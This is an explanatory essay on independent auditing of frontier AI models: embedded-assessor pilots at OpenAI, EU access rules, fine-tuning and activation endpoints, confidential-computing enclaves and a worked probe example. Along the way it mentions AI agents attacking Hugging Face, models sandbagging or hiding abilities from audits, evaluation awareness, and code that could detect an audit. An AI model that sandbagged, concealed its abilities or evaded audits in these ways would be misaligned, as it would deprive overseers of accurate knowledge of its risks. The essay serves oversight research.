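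An auditor with full access to a finished model would still miss much of what matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught that year's attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model could also do serious harm inside its developer before release, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Some risks depend on whether the developer's monitoring covers every use of the model, which an auditor can't learn from the weights.

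### The pledges and the agreements

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, pledged the same on September 12. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, urged companies to start at once. It recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns.

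OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Goodfire specialises in interpretability, METR evaluates what AI agents can do, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab.

| Assessor | What it will study | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, some of them unreleased; training data; test results; monitoring systems; some researchers |
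| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples from checkpoints of that run, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety documents |

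The descriptions for Apollo, METR and Transluce don't mention access to activations, fine-tuning or a copy of the weights. Apollo will get tools and computing power for its own experiments, and METR may run experiments to elicit abilities, so either might end up with more access than the descriptions mention. An assessor who may only sample from a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) sees only the model's replies, as any API customer would.

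Still, assessors who get checkpoints and raw reasoning have more access than ordinary customers, who get OpenAI's reasoning only in encrypted form and can't compare a model with earlier versions of itself. In the experiments with planted secrets, white-box tools had their largest advantage when the auditor could subtract an earlier version's activations from the later version's. An assessor who already has access to several checkpoints would need only their activations to try this.

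The terms on publication are stricter than those on access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, due to start in early December. Transluce will write its own report, but OpenAI will see it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It is not allowed to publish any results about such models, so the public will learn nothing directly about the kind of model that worries Apollo most. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

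OpenAI can refuse requests for further access, though Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment for the work, but OpenAI must approve the staff who do it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a longer, four-month project with six people. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

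Goodfire, the assessor with the clearest access to model internals, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

It is unclear whether these agreements keep Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for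 this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx's complaint is about conversations with employees rather than access to a model's activations. An employee can tell an auditor what the company has stopped testing or where its monitoring has gaps, and a better probe wouldn't reveal either. Nor would a better probe have produced some of the most consequential findings so far. METR's November report, which NPR links to, examined how much AI has sped up Anthropic's development of new models, and it alarmed some people in the field. An auditor with the weights of every Claude model still couldn't measure that speedup, because it depends on how the company works.

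### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. Apollo Research notes that, under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes activations, gradients, logits and the model's written reasoning, "as appropriate". Appendix 3.5 covers independent outside evaluators, and Apollo wants official guidelines on what "state of the art" access means for them. This suggests that a company can sign the Code and still dispute whether outside evaluators need activations.

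Article 92 of the Act itself gives the European Commission a more direct power. The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a company complies when the information the company has supplied isn't enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act's original timetable made this power available from August 2, 2026. The article doesn't name weights or activations, and it gives no rights to auditors the Commission hasn't appointed.

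### Asking about the inside without holding the weights

An auditor rarely needs the weights themselves, because the developer can run the necessary computations on them and share the results.

With a fine-tuning endpoint, the auditor uploads examples, the developer's machines train a copy of the model, and the auditor questions the copy through an API. This access is enough for Deeb and Roger's test of unlearning, which requires only training on some facts and asking about others. It would also have been enough to expose Cedar, the sandbagging model that improved after training on a single demonstration. To measure excess description length, the auditor would also need the loss on each example before the model trains on it, which the developer could report without revealing the weights. The main drawback is that the developer sees the training examples. If these concern dangerous biology,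 a filter against harmful training data may also block the audit that matters most.

An activation endpoint takes a text, a layer and a token, and returns the corresponding activation vector. The vector's length reveals the model's width, which OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer can avoid revealing this by running the auditor's probe on its own machines and returning only the scores, but then the auditor can't explore the same activations with other tools.

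A steering endpoint lets the auditor add a vector to the activations and read the altered replies. Apollo Research argues that if a company has built vectors that make its model less suspicious of being tested, outside evaluators should get equivalent functionality. A switch that only turns the company's vector on and off would not be enough, because an outsider couldn't use it to repeat Anthropic's check with unrelated vectors.

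Auditors could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The OpenAI pilots come close to this, since Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI on devices that OpenAI supplies. Auditors in such a room can follow up on unexpected results without being limited to the operations that an endpoint's designers thought of. But the developer may be able to watch what the auditors try, and could train a later model on their tests.

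### A machine that neither side can look into

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that has seen the questions can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy".

One proposed solution is confidential computing, which protects data even while a machine is processing it (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). The data is encrypted in memory, and the protected environment, called an enclave, allows only limited kinds of input and output.

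Both sides have to be sure what software the enclave is running before they send it anything. Trask and colleagues describe how they can check:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
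3. The chip signs a report containing these hashes and a fresh number chosen by the auditor, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. The auditor compares the hashes with those of the software both sides agreed to. Since the source code is public and always compiles to identical files, the auditor can rebuild it and compute the right values independently.

This procedure, called attestation, guards against a developer fraudulently reporting the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors couldn't detect this fraud from final predictions alone.

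OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), each side could approve or refuse every computation, and the evaluation ran in under two hours once the model and data were in place. But neither side risked much, because the trial used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

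In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a trial using real confidential data in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google DeepMind supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's replies.

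The trial showed that two organisations could agree to put real secrets into the same machine. Reaching such an agreement had been the main obstacle. The trial revealed little about Gemini. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI graded its run alone and gave Google a confidential report, and that nobody published a safety score. The audit was also black-box, because the evaluators used the weights in the enclave only to generate replies.

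### One probe request from start to finish

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (ICML 2026) proposes a way to run white-box audits in such an enclave. It adds an interface that gives the auditor signals from inside the model without revealing the weights, and an exit that limits what can leave. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the interface is a design that still has to be built and tested.

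Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's model distinguishes safety tests from ordinary conversations. The following example combines this design with the procedure from the Gemini trial, using invented numbers.

The auditor prepares 2,000 labelled texts, half with each label, and writes code to train a linear probe at one layer. The auditor debugs the code on a mock model supplied by the company, which accepts the same commands as the real model but contains nothing secret. The two sides agree on the code and on what the auditor will get back, here a single AUC to three decimal places. Once the enclave is running, both sides check its signed report. The company then sends the enclave its weights and the auditor sends it the texts, each over an encrypted connection.

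Inside the enclave, the model reads every text, and the interface passes the activations to the probe's training code. If each text yields one vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits, the activations total 16.4 megabytes. They stay inside the enclave, while the AUC is released. When the enclave shuts down, the key to its memory is lost.

The company's fear is that a dishonest auditor might hide pieces of the weights in the output. An AUC to three decimals has about 1,000 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits. A model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each would take

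$$\frac{10^{11} \times 16}{10} = 1.6 \times 10^{11}$$

such results to smuggle out, or 160 billion requests. If the exit released all the activations instead, about 12,000 requests would have enough room. By this measure, a summary is about 13 million times safer than the raw data.

A limit on the number of bits released doesn't protect every secret, though. A model's width is only a four- or five-digit number, but a company may care more about keeping it secret than about protecting several megabytes of probe scores, so someone still has to judge what each output would reveal.

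A single AUC isn't enough either. The auditor also needs control scores, such as those of a text-only classifier and a probe trained on shuffled labels. Each score reveals only about 10 more bits, so the company has little reason to refuse. But the auditor has to anticipate these checks or request approval again after each surprise, while an employee with the same question could look directly.

Fine-tuning is harder to fit into this scheme. *AI Security Priorities* notes that fine-tuning needs the same protection as ordinary use of the model, and it also takes more memory. The Gemini trial ran a small model on a single graphics processor, an H100, but the largest models need many at once.

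### What the auditor still has to trust

An enclave changes whom the auditor has to trust and with what, but the auditor still has to trust someone. Trask and colleagues say that the machine's owner and the chip's maker could break the protection if they worked together. The protection also fails if the chip's secrets leak, and a flaw in any layer of the software could undo it. Auditors can't inspect the lowest layers because the chip makers keep that code closed. In the Gemini trial, Google Cloud owned the machine, so the company that owned the model also ran the hardware meant to hide the auditor's questions from it. The paper's three suggested layouts for white-box audits spread trust differently and could avoid this arrangement.

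Companies may also want to hide parts of the code that runs their model. Trask and colleagues allow this if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This keeps the auditor's questions private, but it doesn't prove that the hidden code runs the model faithfully. The code could detect an audit and alter the activations without sending any data out.

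Attestation covers only the machine that produces the report, so it doesn't show that customers use the same model as the one in the enclave. The auditor can send non-secret prompts to both the enclave and the public API and compare the replies, with the same uncertainty as in any comparison of text samples. The company could provide a stronger check by also attesting the machines that serve its customers.

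### Should outsiders see what insiders see?

Apollo Research argues that if a company's own evaluation relied on a certain kind of access, outside evaluators should get something equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. For evaluations of whether a model might escape human control, Apollo proposes that evaluators should at least be able to see the model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tune it, and test versions with fewer safeguards. Its main reason is that evaluators limited to text can miss evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

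Apollo says that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and that it materially affects every black-box result. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, telling six models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to how they behaved. Apollo also says that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than it suppresses outputs. Luo and colleagues' work on small models supports this, since the models' representations persisted long after fine-tuning had removed the behaviour. But in the sandbagging game, the deception probe did not fire when Oak was hiding an ability. If governments adopted Apollo's proposals, its own work would become easier and probably more in demand, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

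Developers have real security reasons to limit access. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a thief could remove the safeguards from a model that can help with cyberattacks or weapons. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), who also want evaluations to go deeper than black-box methods, treat the security of remote access as a problem that evaluators have to solve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide that access. It also says that some trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency remain, and that companies have implemented less than is possible.

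Apollo Research suggests that an independent group could review sensitive internals and publish only its conclusion. That would protect trade secrets, but readers would have to trust the group's judgement without seeing its evidence. They would have reason to hesitate, because access to internals doesn't guarantee a sound audit. In *AuditBench*, an investigator with honesty steering found fewer hidden behaviours than one that could only chat, because it pursued false confessions. A reader who sees only "no sign of deception" can't tell whether the auditors ran the right controls. Apollo and Transluce have the right to describe what OpenAI withheld, which helps readers judge how much access the auditors had, but redactions could still remove what readers need to judge the controls.

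Parity alone also gives companies an incentive not to build good internal tools, since they would have to share them with outsiders, while a company that never probes its own models would not have to provide activations. Apollo's separate minimum standard removes much of this problem because it would apply whatever the company does internally. It would also cost companies the most, since those without an interface for activations or fine-tuning would first have to build one for outsiders.
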